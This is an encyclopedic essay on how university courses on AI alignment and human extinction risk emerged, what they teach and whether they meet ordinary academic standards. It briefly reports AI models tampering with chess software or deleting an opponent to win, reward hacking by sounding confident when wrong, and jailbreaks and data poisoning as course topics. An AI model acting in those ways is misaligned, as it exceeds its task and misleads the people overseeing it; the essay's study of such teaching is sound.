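# Whether university courses on AI alignment and human extinction risk should be taught as ordinary academic subjects

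## What would make a course on AI alignment or human extinction an ordinary academic subject?

Since about 2018, universities have offered courses on two new subjects, artificial intelligence (AI) alignment and human extinction. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Courses on human extinction cover how a pandemic, a nuclear war, climate change or an AI system might end the species, and what people could do to prevent it. Some of these courses grew out of student clubs and donor-funded campaigns, and others out of computer science, philosophy and public health departments. Academics, students and critics disagree about whether the courses should have the same place in the curriculum as statistics or political theory, partly because the subjects and the word "ordinary" are loosely defined.

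### The subjects

In *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, a University of Utah course, Brown describes alignment as the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. This is difficult because an instruction rarely contains everything the person had in mind. The Wikipedia article *AI alignment* gives an example from Palisade Research, which told language models to win at chess against a stronger opponent. Some of the models tried to tamper with the game software or delete the opponent, which would have satisfied the literal instruction but not the researchers' intent. A well-known thought experiment describes an extreme case of the same problem, in which a very capable system with the goal of making paper clips causes human extinction because people are in the way of making more.

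AI safety is the wider study of preventing harm from AI systems, and it includes misuse, failure and loss of control as well as alignment. A driverless car that misreads a stop sign in a blizzard is a safety problem but not much of an alignment problem, because the car has the right goal and only failed to recognize the sign.

AI ethics is the study of the moral and social harms of AI, especially present ones. A standard example is a racially biased algorithm that decides who gets a mortgage. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, said in a 2023 Anchorage Daily News article that talk of rogue AI had "hijacked" the conversation about such harms. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has funded much of the growth of AI safety on campuses, replied in the same article that both kinds of harm come from systems that do not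 behave as their programmers intended. This explanation fits some cases better than others, because a lender may be content with a biased algorithm, which then causes harm while doing what its owner wants. The AI ethics and AI safety research communities are separate enough that Stanford held a meeting in November 2023 to get them talking, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

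An existential risk is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Extinction risk covers only the first kind, such as a nuclear war followed by a winter that starves everyone. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived. Existential risk studies is the small academic field that examines these dangers, whatever their source.

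The definition of "existential risk" needs more care than the others because it can include a moral theory. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) traces the usual wording to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined an existential risk as one that threatens either premature extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of the potential for "desirable future development". Someone has to decide what is desirable, and Bostrom ties it to reaching a very advanced state of technology. By that standard, Cremer and Kemp point out, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe. They propose separating the study of how extinction could happen from the ethics of whether, and why, it would be bad. This matters for a course because students ought to know when they are learning climate science and when they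 are learning moral philosophy. A lecturer can explain how soot from burning cities might cool the climate without any theory about the value of people who do not yet exist, but needs such a theory to use "existential risk" in Bostrom's sense.

### What "ordinary" means in practice

Universities have no common definition of an ordinary course, but their procedures are similar enough to identify eight features: departmental approval, credit, a responsible academic, prerequisites, a public syllabus, fair grading, student evaluation, and the possibility of another teacher taking over. These are a minimum, because they concern only a course's form, and a dull or mistaken course could have all eight.

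An ordinary academic course first needs the university's approval. At Sonoma State University, whose *Course Proposals* page is typical, a new course needs a formal proposal with a sample syllabus. An approved course carries credit, since its hours count towards a degree and the university is accountable for what it certifies. It also has a named academic responsible for the teaching and marks.

Prerequisites show that a course builds on earlier study. *CS 2881R*, Harvard's graduate course on AI safety, requires proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, plus the basics of machine learning (Barak, 2025). A first-year course can reasonably have no prerequisites, since Sonoma State assumes no background in any subject at that level.

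A public syllabus lets people outside the classroom see what students read and how much. Montgomery's (2023) syllabus for *POL 444*, a half-credit political science course on global catastrophic risks at Reed College, gives the total page count, 1,826, at the top.

Grading matters more here than in most subjects, because critics suspect that these courses reward belief. To be an ordinary academic subject, a course must let students earn top marks whatever they conclude. In Princeton's *COS 598A*, a seminar on AI safety and alignment, debates about research papers make up 35% of the grade, and each panel has one presenter, two critics and two proponents, so attacking a paper is part of the assigned work. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S*, a course on alignment, asks for a project with a novel intellectual contribution and empirical results. A finding that an alleged danger does not appear would meet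 that standard as well as a finding that it does.

Students evaluate an ordinary course with the same questionnaire used for other courses, and their ratings are compared with those of other courses. For Barak's course, 44 of 65 students responded (Harvard, 2025). The 35 who rated the course overall gave it a mean of 4.43 out of 5, against 3.99 for the department. People who choose a demanding elective tend to like it, so the score is weak evidence of quality. The course is still ordinary in this respect, because the university surveyed its students and reported the department's average alongside their rating.

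The last feature is the hardest to meet. A course that depends on one enthusiast ends when that person leaves, and it may consist of little more than their opinions. Princeton's example is somewhat reassuring. *Teaching* lists a seminar called AI Safety & Alignment that Elad Hazan taught there in autumn 2023, and in 2025 his colleague Peter Henderson taught COS 598A under the same title. At Harvard, Barak's head teaching fellow published the course's materials and logistics in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* so that other universities could run something similar. Handing over a course is harder in a young field. In *About This Course* (2024), the instructor of an alignment course at the University of Toronto warned students that alignment is a very new area that had developed mostly outside academia. A successor therefore lacks the range of textbooks available to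 a new teacher of microeconomics.

### From reading group to degree

These subjects reach students in several forms, and only some of them try to have the eight features.

The reading group is the lightest format. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), which a student club at MIT ran in the summer, lasts eight weeks, meets weekly in small sections and sets no work outside the meetings. Such a group has no need to fail anyone, but it tends to suit people who are already interested. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, which introduced an online course on the safety of machine learning from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, made the same criticism of the material then available. It said that most of this material assumed a reader unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI, and that no earlier course had the lectures, readings and assignments that a university would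 expect.

Student-led courses for credit fall between student clubs and departmental courses, and universities treat them differently. Dartmouth's *Student-Initiated Seminars* rules let a faculty committee approve a seminar as a regular course for a single offering, with a faculty member taking part and giving the grades. Stanford keeps its student-led courses further from the normal curriculum. Its *Student Initiated Courses* policy, in the 2023–24 bulletin, limits them to one or two units and 20 students, allows only "satisfactory" or "no credit" as results, and counts the units towards a degree as "activity" units. Undergraduates may teach an approved course, but a faculty sponsor must be the instructor of record and must explain in writing how they will supervise it.

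A regular course has departmental approval, full credit and a teacher from the academic staff. A regular course on another subject can also cover alignment or extinction risk. MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2025), for example, devoted one of its weekly sessions to AI.

A full degree is the largest commitment, since it needs a sequence of courses and enough staff to teach them every year. The nearest thing at Stanford is a track called "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions" within the major in Science, Technology and Society. According to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction*, the track came out of the university's extinction class but also covers disasters that would kill many people without endangering the species, such as a large earthquake in the Bay Area or a campaign of genocide. That breadth may make the track possible, because earthquakes and genocide already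 have scholars, data and departments.

### Stanford, where most of the forms exist side by side

Stanford is a useful case because it has had most of these forms within a few years, and some of the same people were involved in several of them.

The extinction class came first. Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, and Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine and an epidemiologist, developed it from 2018 for first-year students. It covers pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), in The Stanford Daily, reported that by May 2020 the course was in its second year and had about 100 students. That spring's syllabus, *Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), lists four units, two lectures a week and two weekly discussion sections. The course has since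 moved to another first-year programme as COLLEGE 107, with the same title, units and professors. By most of the tests above, it was an ordinary course from the beginning, though whether it could continue without Edwards and Luby is still untested.

Alignment took longer to become a subject students could study for credit. According to Gabriel Mukobi's *The Tree of Life*, Stanford's effective altruism club, part of a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, ran a reading group on alignment in spring 2022. Mukobi, then an undergraduate, set up a separate alignment club and in September 2022 emailed students an invitation to a student-led seminar for credit. The seminar probably ran under the rules for student-initiated courses, which would have limited it to 20 people. By mid-2023 about 100 students had completed the club's introductory and intermediate discussions, so most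 of them were probably in groups without credit.

In 2023 Edwards told a reporter, whose article ran in the Anchorage Daily News, that a new postdoctoral fellow, rather than students or outside experts, would soon lead a class on alignment in the computer science department. He said it would be "a regular Stanford class".

The class Edwards described was very probably CS120, Introduction to AI Safety. According to Stanford's *Max Lamparth* page, Lamparth took his doctorate in Munich in August 2023, held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford and created CS120, with Edwards and Luby among the advisers on his research and teaching. He worked in Clark Barrett's computer science group. This fits every detail Edwards gave, but the match is still an inference. By September 2024 there was another candidate, CS 362, Research in AI Alignment, for which Fronsdal (2024), in *Resume*, lists a teaching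 assistantship. The schedule that Stanford (2024) published for CS120 that autumn is also a year later than the class Edwards had in mind, though it may not be for the first offering.

Whichever class Edwards meant, CS120 shows what changes when the subject enters a department:

| Form at Stanford | Credit | Who is responsible | Work and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading group, spring 2022 | None | Student organisers | Readings and discussion, no marks |
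| Student-led seminar, autumn 2022 (if under the usual rules) | 1–2 units | Faculty sponsor, with students teaching | Satisfactory or no credit |
| Preventing Human Extinction | 4 units | Two professors | Academic reading, fiction, discussion and writing |
| CS120, Introduction to AI Safety | 3 units | Postdoctoral instructor | Weekly quizzes, project, peer reviews, letter grades |

In the autumn 2025 edition, described in Stanford (2025), an A requires at least 89%. A third of the grade comes from a final project, which can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, and a twelfth comes from the quality of two peer reviews. Attendance is compulsory, the schedule is public, and students can send anonymous comments at any time. The readings are mainly technical research papers. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* page, which also lists the course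 as STS 10, sets no strict prerequisite but notes that some knowledge of machine learning helps.

CS120 therefore does well on most of the eight features. Outside experts give single guest lectures, which is common in computer science and leaves the instructor in charge. Like the extinction class, CS120 depends heavily on one person. Lamparth created the course and gave most of the lectures in both 2024 and 2025. The problem is more serious for CS120 because a professor can keep a course going for twenty years, while a postdoctoral fellow has a temporary post and usually has to leave the course to somebody else. CS120 will be fully ordinary once another instructor has taught it.

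### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says these courses do or don't belong at a university may be answering any of three questions, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

The most basic question is whether students should study the material at all. Someone can say yes and still think the fears are exaggerated, as Edwards does. Asked in 2023 whether AI could take over the computers it would need to end humanity, he answered "Not happening", and he ranked climate change as the bigger threat. But he also thought there should be room to think about AI safety. Doubting that AI will cause extinction is therefore not by itself a reason to leave the subject out, just as doubts about an economic theory don't keep it from being taught. Opponents need a stronger argument, either that there is too little reliable knowledge to teach or that the time would do more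 good elsewhere.

Universities can teach about dangerous AI without giving it a separate course, as MIT does in a single session and Stanford does in the fourth part of its extinction class. The material could also fit in a technology ethics course. An established Stanford course on ethics, public policy and technological change, listed in Stanford HAI's *Courses*, has AI and autonomous systems as one of its five units. One session is enough to explain why some researchers are worried, but a separate alignment course would be justified by the time students need to learn how to test a model or read the technical papers critically. Epidemiology, climate science and international relations already cover the parts of an extinction course, so a separate one has to teach something by comparing those parts, such as why governments neglect rare disasters of every kind.

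Finally, a teacher may argue for a conclusion if the course treats opposing views fairly. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, a course on systems far more capable than people, asks in its description why some people rank these risks with pandemics and nuclear war while others call them overhyped. Teachers disagree about this too. Luby found the arguments about AI more persuasive than Edwards did, and changed the order of his AI lessons to help students see the imminent risks. Many university teachers hold views on their subjects. A lecturer can say openly that she expects a catastrophe and still run a fair course if she sets the best sceptical papers and will give a sceptical essay the top mark. Students are worse served by a lecturer who never states an opinion but sets readings from only one side, and they will find that bias harder to notice.

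## How did these courses spread, and how many professors teach them now?

Regular courses on AI alignment were rare before autumn 2023. Since then, about ten professors are known to have taught one on alignment or AI safety, most of them in North American computer science departments. Courses on human extinction risk spread a little earlier and have 17 known teachers, some of whom are not professors. Nobody keeps a complete list of either kind of course, so both figures are minimums.

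### Research centres and the first courses

Universities researched these subjects well before they taught them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (it closed in 2024), and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in 2016 to work on AI systems that people can keep under control. CHAI (2020) reported 9 faculty investigators and 18 affiliate faculty, with branches at Michigan and Cornell.

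A research centre can run for years without offering a course, because its staff often hold research posts and departments control the curriculum. CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists many research associates and project managers. It also lists an assistant professor in Global Risk and Resilience, a subject that Cambridge now teaches.

The first courses on AI safety date from 2018. That spring, Dorsa Sadigh ran a seminar in Stanford's computer science department, *CS 521* (2018), which consisted mainly of guest talks. Students had to attend six of the eight talks for credit. In the same term, Chad DeChant taught Columbia's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018), which met twice a week. In the autumn, Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch taught a Berkeley course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can act competently across a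 broad range of tasks. Berkeley's course was the closest of the three to alignment in the strict sense.

Few departments followed. When Roger Grosse taught alignment at the University of Toronto in winter 2024, he told students that, as far as he knew, it was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course. Three of the four earlier courses had started within the previous six months. The other was probably Berkeley's, which would mean that about five years had passed without a new one. Grosse also used a narrow definition. Including the Stanford and Columbia courses of spring 2018, which dealt with safety more broadly, would make Toronto's at least the seventh.

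Courses on extinction spread during those five years. Stanford's first-year class began in 2018–19. *Example syllabus existential risks* suggests that Simon Friederich was already teaching a course on existential risks at Groningen in the Netherlands before Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* came out in March 2020. In spring 2021, the physicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans started "Are We Doomed?" at the University of Chicago, and Shelly Kagan taught "Ethics and the Future" at Yale. MIT's Safeguarding the Future followed in spring 2022. The teachers of these courses could build on ethics, climate science and the study of nuclear war, and they did not need a computer science department to release anyone to teach them.

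### Student clubs

Student clubs on AI safety grew much faster than courses. In July 2023 the Anchorage Daily News reported that clubs had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half. The same article said Open Philanthropy supported "dozens" of clubs, without explaining the difference. *AI safety university organizing*, an undated guide based on the opinions of organisers at 13 clubs, gives a total of about 70, up from almost none a few years earlier. Many had split off from effective altruism clubs.

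More recent figures come from organisations that exist to increase the number of clubs. Kairos (2026), which started in mid-2024, reported that its programme for club organisers had grown from 15 people a semester to more than 100, though one club may have several organisers. AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring*, an appeal from a project that works with Kairos, found clubs at only 37 of the top 100 American universities.

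The project's list of universities without a club includes New York University, although the Anchorage Daily News reported in 2023 that it had one. Either the club closed or the two sources used different standards. Counting every club ever started would therefore overstate the number now active.

Clubs are also a poor guide to where the courses are. The same list shows no club at the University of Southern California, but *Courses on longtermism*, a list kept by Stafforini, includes a course there by Jeff Sanford Russell called "The end of the world". At Princeton and Harvard, established computer science professors taught the first alignment and safety courses. Stanford is the clearest case of a club's seminar coming before a departmental course.

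### Regular courses since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the cluster of new courses that Grosse described began the next academic year. Elad Hazan's Princeton seminar in autumn 2023 was one of the first. Stanford's CS120 was running by autumn 2024, and Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. In 2026, Scott Niekum taught alignment at UMass Amherst, and Galen Pogoncheff taught *AI alignment* in the computing programme of a small college within UC Santa Barbara.

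The subject has also reached mathematics departments. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026) announces Mathematics for AI Safety, which Yevgeny Liokumovich is teaching at the University of Toronto this autumn. The announcement cites a course of the same name by Lionel Levine at Cornell. Toronto therefore has two professors in different departments who have taught the subject, so it depends less on a single person than most universities do.

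In Europe the formats vary more. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) is an ordinary German lecture course for master's students, with weekly exercises and 6 credit points. The University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) lasted five days. All Oxford students could attend the lectures, but only members of one doctoral programme did the laboratory work and wrote a 1,500-word report for assessment. Each would count as one course in a tally, although Tübingen's ran for a whole semester.

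### Japan and China

*Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), written for a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, compares AI safety teaching in Japan and elsewhere. Its sample, which it describes as illustrative, has three entries from Japan and six from outside it. Of the six from outside Japan, only three are regular university courses centred on safety: Stanford's CS120, Princeton's seminar and a Carnegie Mellon course on trustworthy AI. The others are a student-led class at Berkeley, an engineering ethics course at MIT and the programmes of BlueDot Impact, which is not a university.

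The Japanese entries are a University of Tokyo course on AI and social justice, a set of electives at Tsukuba, and non-credit workshops at Tokyo and Kyoto. Phan and colleagues conclude that Japanese universities mostly teach ethics and general literacy and offer less practice in testing systems for dangerous faults. Students' worries may be part of the reason. In a 2021 survey of Japanese students they cite, unemployment accounted for 58% of moral concerns about AI and malicious AI for 3%.

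The comparison is reasonable as a broad picture, but its individual ratings are less reliable. For example, according to the text, Princeton's seminar includes coding projects that repeat or extend published safety papers, but the table lists its technical practice as "limited".

Phan and colleagues also built their own course at a private science and engineering university, apparently Shibaura in Tokyo, where two of them work. In 2024 it enrolled 35 students, mainly postgraduates, who met for three and a half hours on seven Wednesday mornings. The course involved no programming. Teams chose a way an AI system might fail, planned how to test for it and proposed a remedy. Attendance counted for 20% of the mark, a midterm presentation for 30%, and the final presentation and report for 50%.

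Nineteen students answered the university's survey. Sixteen said they had at least partly achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Some wanted more coding and fewer guest lectures. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to reply, and they did not test anyone before and after the course. One team's project became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. The course gives better evidence that a university can start this kind of teaching with few resources than of how much students learned.

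China has no entry in either Stafforini's list or the survey by Phan and colleagues. That is weak evidence about what Chinese universities teach, because Stafforini adds courses as he finds or hears about them, and Phan and colleagues were choosing examples. Researchers at Peking University led a large survey of alignment research in 2023, so at least one Chinese university has people who could teach the subject.

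### Degree programmes

None of these lists includes a degree in AI alignment. The University of Cambridge does offer a master's degree on global catastrophic and existential risk, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, which also covers policies meant to reduce these risks. Like Stanford's track on catastrophic risks, the MPhil covers more than extinction. Applications opened in September 2026 for entry in October 2027. Students can go on to doctoral work, and Cambridge also offers a PhD in the subject.

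AI ethics got its own master's degree first. Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* announced a two-year part-time Cambridge degree whose first students would start in October 2021. AI governance is next, with an Oxford master's that expects its first students in 2027–28, according to the University of Oxford's *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc to prepare future leaders*. A master's in technical safety is only planned. The organisers of the *AI Evaluation Programme*, which trains people to test AI systems, call the programme a foundation for "the first MSc in the field".

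### How many professors?

The table gives the first known date of each course and the position of whoever taught it. "Professor" includes assistant and associate professors, some of whom do not yet have permanent posts.

| University and course | First known offering | Department or programme | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment and AI safety** | | | |
| Stanford, Seminar on AI Safety | Spring 2018 | Computer science | Professor |
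| Columbia, AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy | Spring 2018 | Computer science | Instructor, rank not listed |
| Berkeley, Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence | Autumn 2018 | Computer science | Professor and research scientist |
| Princeton, AI Safety & Alignment | Autumn 2023 | Computer science | Professor, then a second professor in 2025 |
| Toronto, AI Alignment | Winter 2024 | Computer science | Professor |
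| Stanford, Introduction to AI Safety | By autumn 2024 | Computer science | Postdoctoral fellow |
| Shibaura (probably), seven-week intensive | 2024 | Science and engineering | Academic staff |
| Harvard, AI Safety | Autumn 2025 | Computer science | Professor, part time |
| University of Oxford, AI Safety and Alignment | October 2025 | Doctoral programme in engineering | Research fellow |
| UC Santa Barbara, AI Alignment | Winter 2026 | Computing, College of Creative Studies | Instructor, rank not listed |
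| UMass Amherst, AI Alignment | By spring 2026 | Computer science | Professor |
| University of Tübingen, AI Safety | Summer 2026 | Machine learning | Three research group leaders |
| Toronto, Mathematics for AI Safety | Autumn 2026 | Mathematics | Professor |
| **Extinction and existential risk** | | | |
| Stanford, Preventing Human Extinction | 2018–19 | First-year programme | Two professors |
| Groningen, Existential Risks | Before March 2020 | Philosophy | Professor |
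| Chicago, Are We Doomed? | Spring 2021 | Physics and sociology | Two professors |
| Yale, Ethics and the Future | Spring 2021 | Philosophy | Professor |
| MIT, Safeguarding the Future | Spring 2022 | Media Lab | Professor and journalist |

Ten professors are known to have taught alignment and safety courses since about 2023. They are Hazan and Peter Henderson at Princeton, Grosse and Liokumovich at Toronto, Barak at Harvard, Levine at Cornell, Daniel Brown at Utah, Niekum at UMass Amherst, and Phan and Kamioka in Tokyo.

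Fewer are teaching in any one year. Seven of the alignment and safety courses in the table ran between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. Only three of their nine teachers, Barak, Niekum and Liokumovich, were clearly professors. Barak's Harvard post is part time because he also works at OpenAI, as he explains in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*.

Stafforini lists 14 courses on extinction and longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a leading moral priority. A student initiative runs one, and the other 13 have 17 named teachers at ten universities in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. Most entries have no date, so some of these people may have stopped teaching their course years ago.

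The evidence supports an estimate of dozens of professors teaching these courses worldwide. More academics could probably teach alignment than do. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, has a list called *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*. It has almost 60 rows, but it is meant to help students find a research supervisor and does not record who teaches a course.

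Counts of these courses can be too high or too low. They are too high when a seminar that ran only once still has a web page, or when a course returns under a new number. Princeton's course was COS 597Q under Hazan and COS 598A under Henderson, so a search by course number would count it twice. Departments often use such numbers for special topics, so a professor can try out a course without asking for a permanent place in the catalogue, and the course can lapse without anyone deciding to close it.

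The count leaves out other courses. Carnegie Mellon's Trustworthy AI covers data poisoning and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but a search for "alignment" or "safety" in course titles would miss it. The count also omits single sessions in other courses and club reading groups like the one at MAIA. The evidence for a course can also be lost, which weakens volunteer lists. Bruce Schneier told Stafforini that the materials for his Harvard course on catastrophic risk no longer exist.

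### The much larger growth of AI degrees

Universities can expand a subject quickly when they want to. Times Higher Education's *‘Flexibility needed’ to keep AI degrees relevant as demand soars* (2026) reported that 10,825 students were on AI programmes in Britain in 2024–25, 19% more than a year earlier and three times as many as in 2019–20. Two-thirds were on taught postgraduate courses, and 56% came from abroad. Simon Sweeney, a professor at York, suggested in the same article that universities are pitching these courses to international students for the fee income.

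American figures show the same growth. The College Fix's *Universities report boom in AI courses, degrees amid surging employer demand* puts enrollment in MIT's AI major at 328 in 2025–26, up from 37 three years earlier. National totals are less certain. The article quotes an estimate of nearly 200 AI majors, while a search of more than 560 institutions that produce most American computer science graduates yielded 66 majors for analysis. Counts of alignment courses deserve even less trust, since counts of entire degrees can differ by a factor of three.

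Alignment courses are tiny by comparison. Harvard's had about 70 students, Shibaura's had 35, and Toronto's mathematics course has room for 60. A single course also involves much less study than a degree.

More AI degrees do not necessarily mean more teaching on alignment. The Los Angeles Times' *USC and UCLA bet big on AI to meet soaring student, job* (2026) found that nearly all the new programmes it examined require an ethics course, but a department can meet that requirement without mentioning alignment. Stanford and Berkeley, among the first to teach AI safety, still have no undergraduate degree in AI.

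### What slows adoption

Lack of student interest is an unlikely explanation, at least at the best-known universities. At Harvard, 274 people filled in an interest form for the course, about four for every place. Outside universities, Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round of its research training programme and expected to accept somewhat more than 500.

The shortage of computer science teachers is a better explanation. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) reports a preliminary survey of American computing departments by the Computing Research Association. Of the respondents, 95% named a lack of available faculty as the top obstacle to teaching more AI, and 61% said their institution should offer more AI courses or sections. A department that cannot staff enough sections of introductory machine learning has a good reason to staff those first.

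Computer science enrolments had grown much faster than the faculty, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributed to universities creating too few posts. It found little evidence for the common view that technology companies were hiring the professors away. The number of new PhDs entering academia each year had stayed roughly constant, and many graduates still wanted academic careers. CSET said it could not be certain that a teaching gap existed. If its explanation is right, training more alignment researchers would not by itself produce more courses, because universities would also have to pay for positions.

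A first course in a new subject also takes a lot of work. Harvard's course needed a professor and four teaching fellows for about 70 students. The head teaching fellow wrote in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that he had spent a great deal of time on the course. He was unsure whether compiling a long list of possible research projects had been worth the effort, since only about five projects came from it. Grading rules were sometimes not ready when students received an assignment. Later versions of the course should take less work.

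Academic careers give young researchers little reason to volunteer to teach these courses. Hiring and promotion in computer science depend heavily on peer-reviewed papers, but much of the early work on alignment appeared on internet forums, so someone who made a reputation there had little to show a hiring committee. Edwards told the Anchorage Daily News that the forums worked like a form of peer review but left out academic experts. Consistent with this, Hazan at Princeton and Barak at Harvard were already established in other parts of computer science before they taught safety. One commenter on the Harvard account made a stronger claim, that academic selection keeps the people most worried about AI from teaching such courses. The commenter gave no data, and a shortage of academic jobs would keep many of the same people out.

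The clubs themselves may have slowed the spread of courses. In the 2022 plan for Stanford's alignment club, Gabriel Mukobi wrote that it would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". That may have protected the club's reputation, but it is professors who can propose a regular course. The organisations around the clubs also direct students towards jobs outside universities. Kairos counts about 80 people who took full-time posts at AI safety organisations after its programmes, and estimates that its most promising participants now start to have an effect within five to nine months. Some have dropped out of university to do so. A doctorate takes several years and a permanent academic post usually takes longer, so a student who expects dangerous AI soon has a strong reason not to become a professor.

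Universities can partly make up for the shortage of teachers by sharing them. Liokumovich's course is open online to students from other universities. It is free if their university is a sponsor or affiliate of the Fields Institute and costs 500 Canadian dollars otherwise. Students whose own departments have nobody to teach alignment can therefore take it, although their universities still have to decide whether it counts towards a degree.

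## What do the courses teach, and what do students get from them?

Courses on AI alignment mostly teach students how to train AI systems, test them and find their faults, and spend little class time on human extinction. Courses on extinction compare several threats to humanity, usually including AI, and require no technical background. Students rated Harvard's alignment course well above the department's average, but ratings are a poor measure of learning. There is even less evidence about how the courses affect students' beliefs, careers or anxiety, partly because the surveys at Harvard and Shibaura took place only once, at the end of the course.

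### What the technical courses have in common

The technical courses at Toronto, Princeton, Utah, Oxford, Stanford and Harvard all cover learning from human preferences, a method that companies use to turn a program that predicts text into a helpful chatbot. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Alignment can fail at this last step. If people tend to prefer confident answers, the model can raise its score by sounding confident when it is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

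Most of the courses also teach jailbreaks, which are requests specially worded to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Interpretability, the search for the causes of a model's behaviour in its internal calculations, is just as common. So is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. A manager who can't read code has this problem when a model writes her company's software.

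The reading lists overlap enough to suggest that the subject is acquiring a standard literature. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences is on the lists for Brown's *Human-AI Alignment* at Utah, Barak's course at Harvard, and the two Princeton seminars (Hazan's *AI Safety & Alignment* and Henderson's 2025 seminar of the same name). All four also include OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

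The courses also share some guest speakers. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, spoke at Princeton, Harvard and Stanford in 2025. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was on the programme at Oxford in October and at Harvard three weeks later.

### Where the technical courses differ

Brown's course is mainly about machines that learn from people or help them. Students start with imitation learning, in which a robot copies a person's actions, and move on to inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers the person's goal from those actions. A robot car that only copies a driver may swerve where she swerved yesterday to avoid a pothole, even if the pothole has gone, while one that has inferred her goal will swerve only when there is a pothole. Later classes cover robotic arms and other devices that a person and a computer control together. Much of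 this would fit in a robotics course, and a student could do well without any interest in extinction.

According to *About This Course*, roughly the first half of Roger Grosse's course at Toronto deals with idealised models of powerful AI, such as a planner that always finds the best way to reach its goal. Students can often work out exactly how such a model would behave, then change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. The second half covers practical methods for language models. Grosse told students it was unclear how well the concept of alignment fits language models, and made this one of the course's questions.

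Stanford's *Aligning Superintelligence* deals only with future systems and leaves out misuse, biased products and misinformation. It also leaves out the problem of combining the wishes of people who disagree, which Grosse's course includes. The Stanford notes start from the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. One of the papers, *The Off-Switch Game*, models whether a machine would let a person turn it off. It finds that a machine has a reason to allow this if it is unsure what the person wants, because the person's decision gives it information.

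Princeton's course moved closer to AI ethics when its teacher changed. In 2023 Hazan opened the course description by asking what "existential and social risks" modern AI systems pose. In 2025 Henderson kept much of the description but asked about "safety risks" instead. Hazan left out fairness because other Princeton courses cover it, while Henderson's suggested readings include a study of software that helps officials screen calls about child maltreatment. Henderson also gave one meeting to law and the concentration of power and another to economics.

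The University of Oxford's five-day course covered a similar range of topics. Its doctoral students began their laboratory work with grid worlds, small simulated mazes where a program can exploit a loophole in its instructions or learn the wrong goal. On the third day they tried activation patching, which copies part of a language model's internal calculation from one run into another to find out what that part does.

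### Courses on threats to humanity

Much of Preventing Human Extinction, a first-year class at Stanford, is about why people find it hard to think about dangers on that scale. One reason, according to Stanford's 2020 account of the class, is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Most people can picture a flood more easily than a nuclear winter, so they may worry about floods more. To correct for this, the teachers assign some fiction, including a David Mitchell short story from a collection about a damaged planet.

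Students also criticise "silver bullet" solutions, in which one hero or invention saves everyone. Edwards and Luby prefer the term "silver buckshot", meaning many partial measures at once. They taught the class in spring 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. They did not consider COVID-19 an existential threat and thought an engineered disease was more likely to be one. A student said the outbreak let the class spend less time proving that pandemics are dangerous and more time on policy.

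Chicago's class ranged more widely. *Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2024) lists nine weekly meetings of almost three hours, each with a guest. Subjects included nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, AI, misinformation, utopias and government policy. Students read the main report of the UN climate panel, journalism, parts of Plato's *Republic* and an E. M. Forster story, and they had to watch the film *Contagion*. According to the University of Chicago, at least an hour of each meeting went to discussion.

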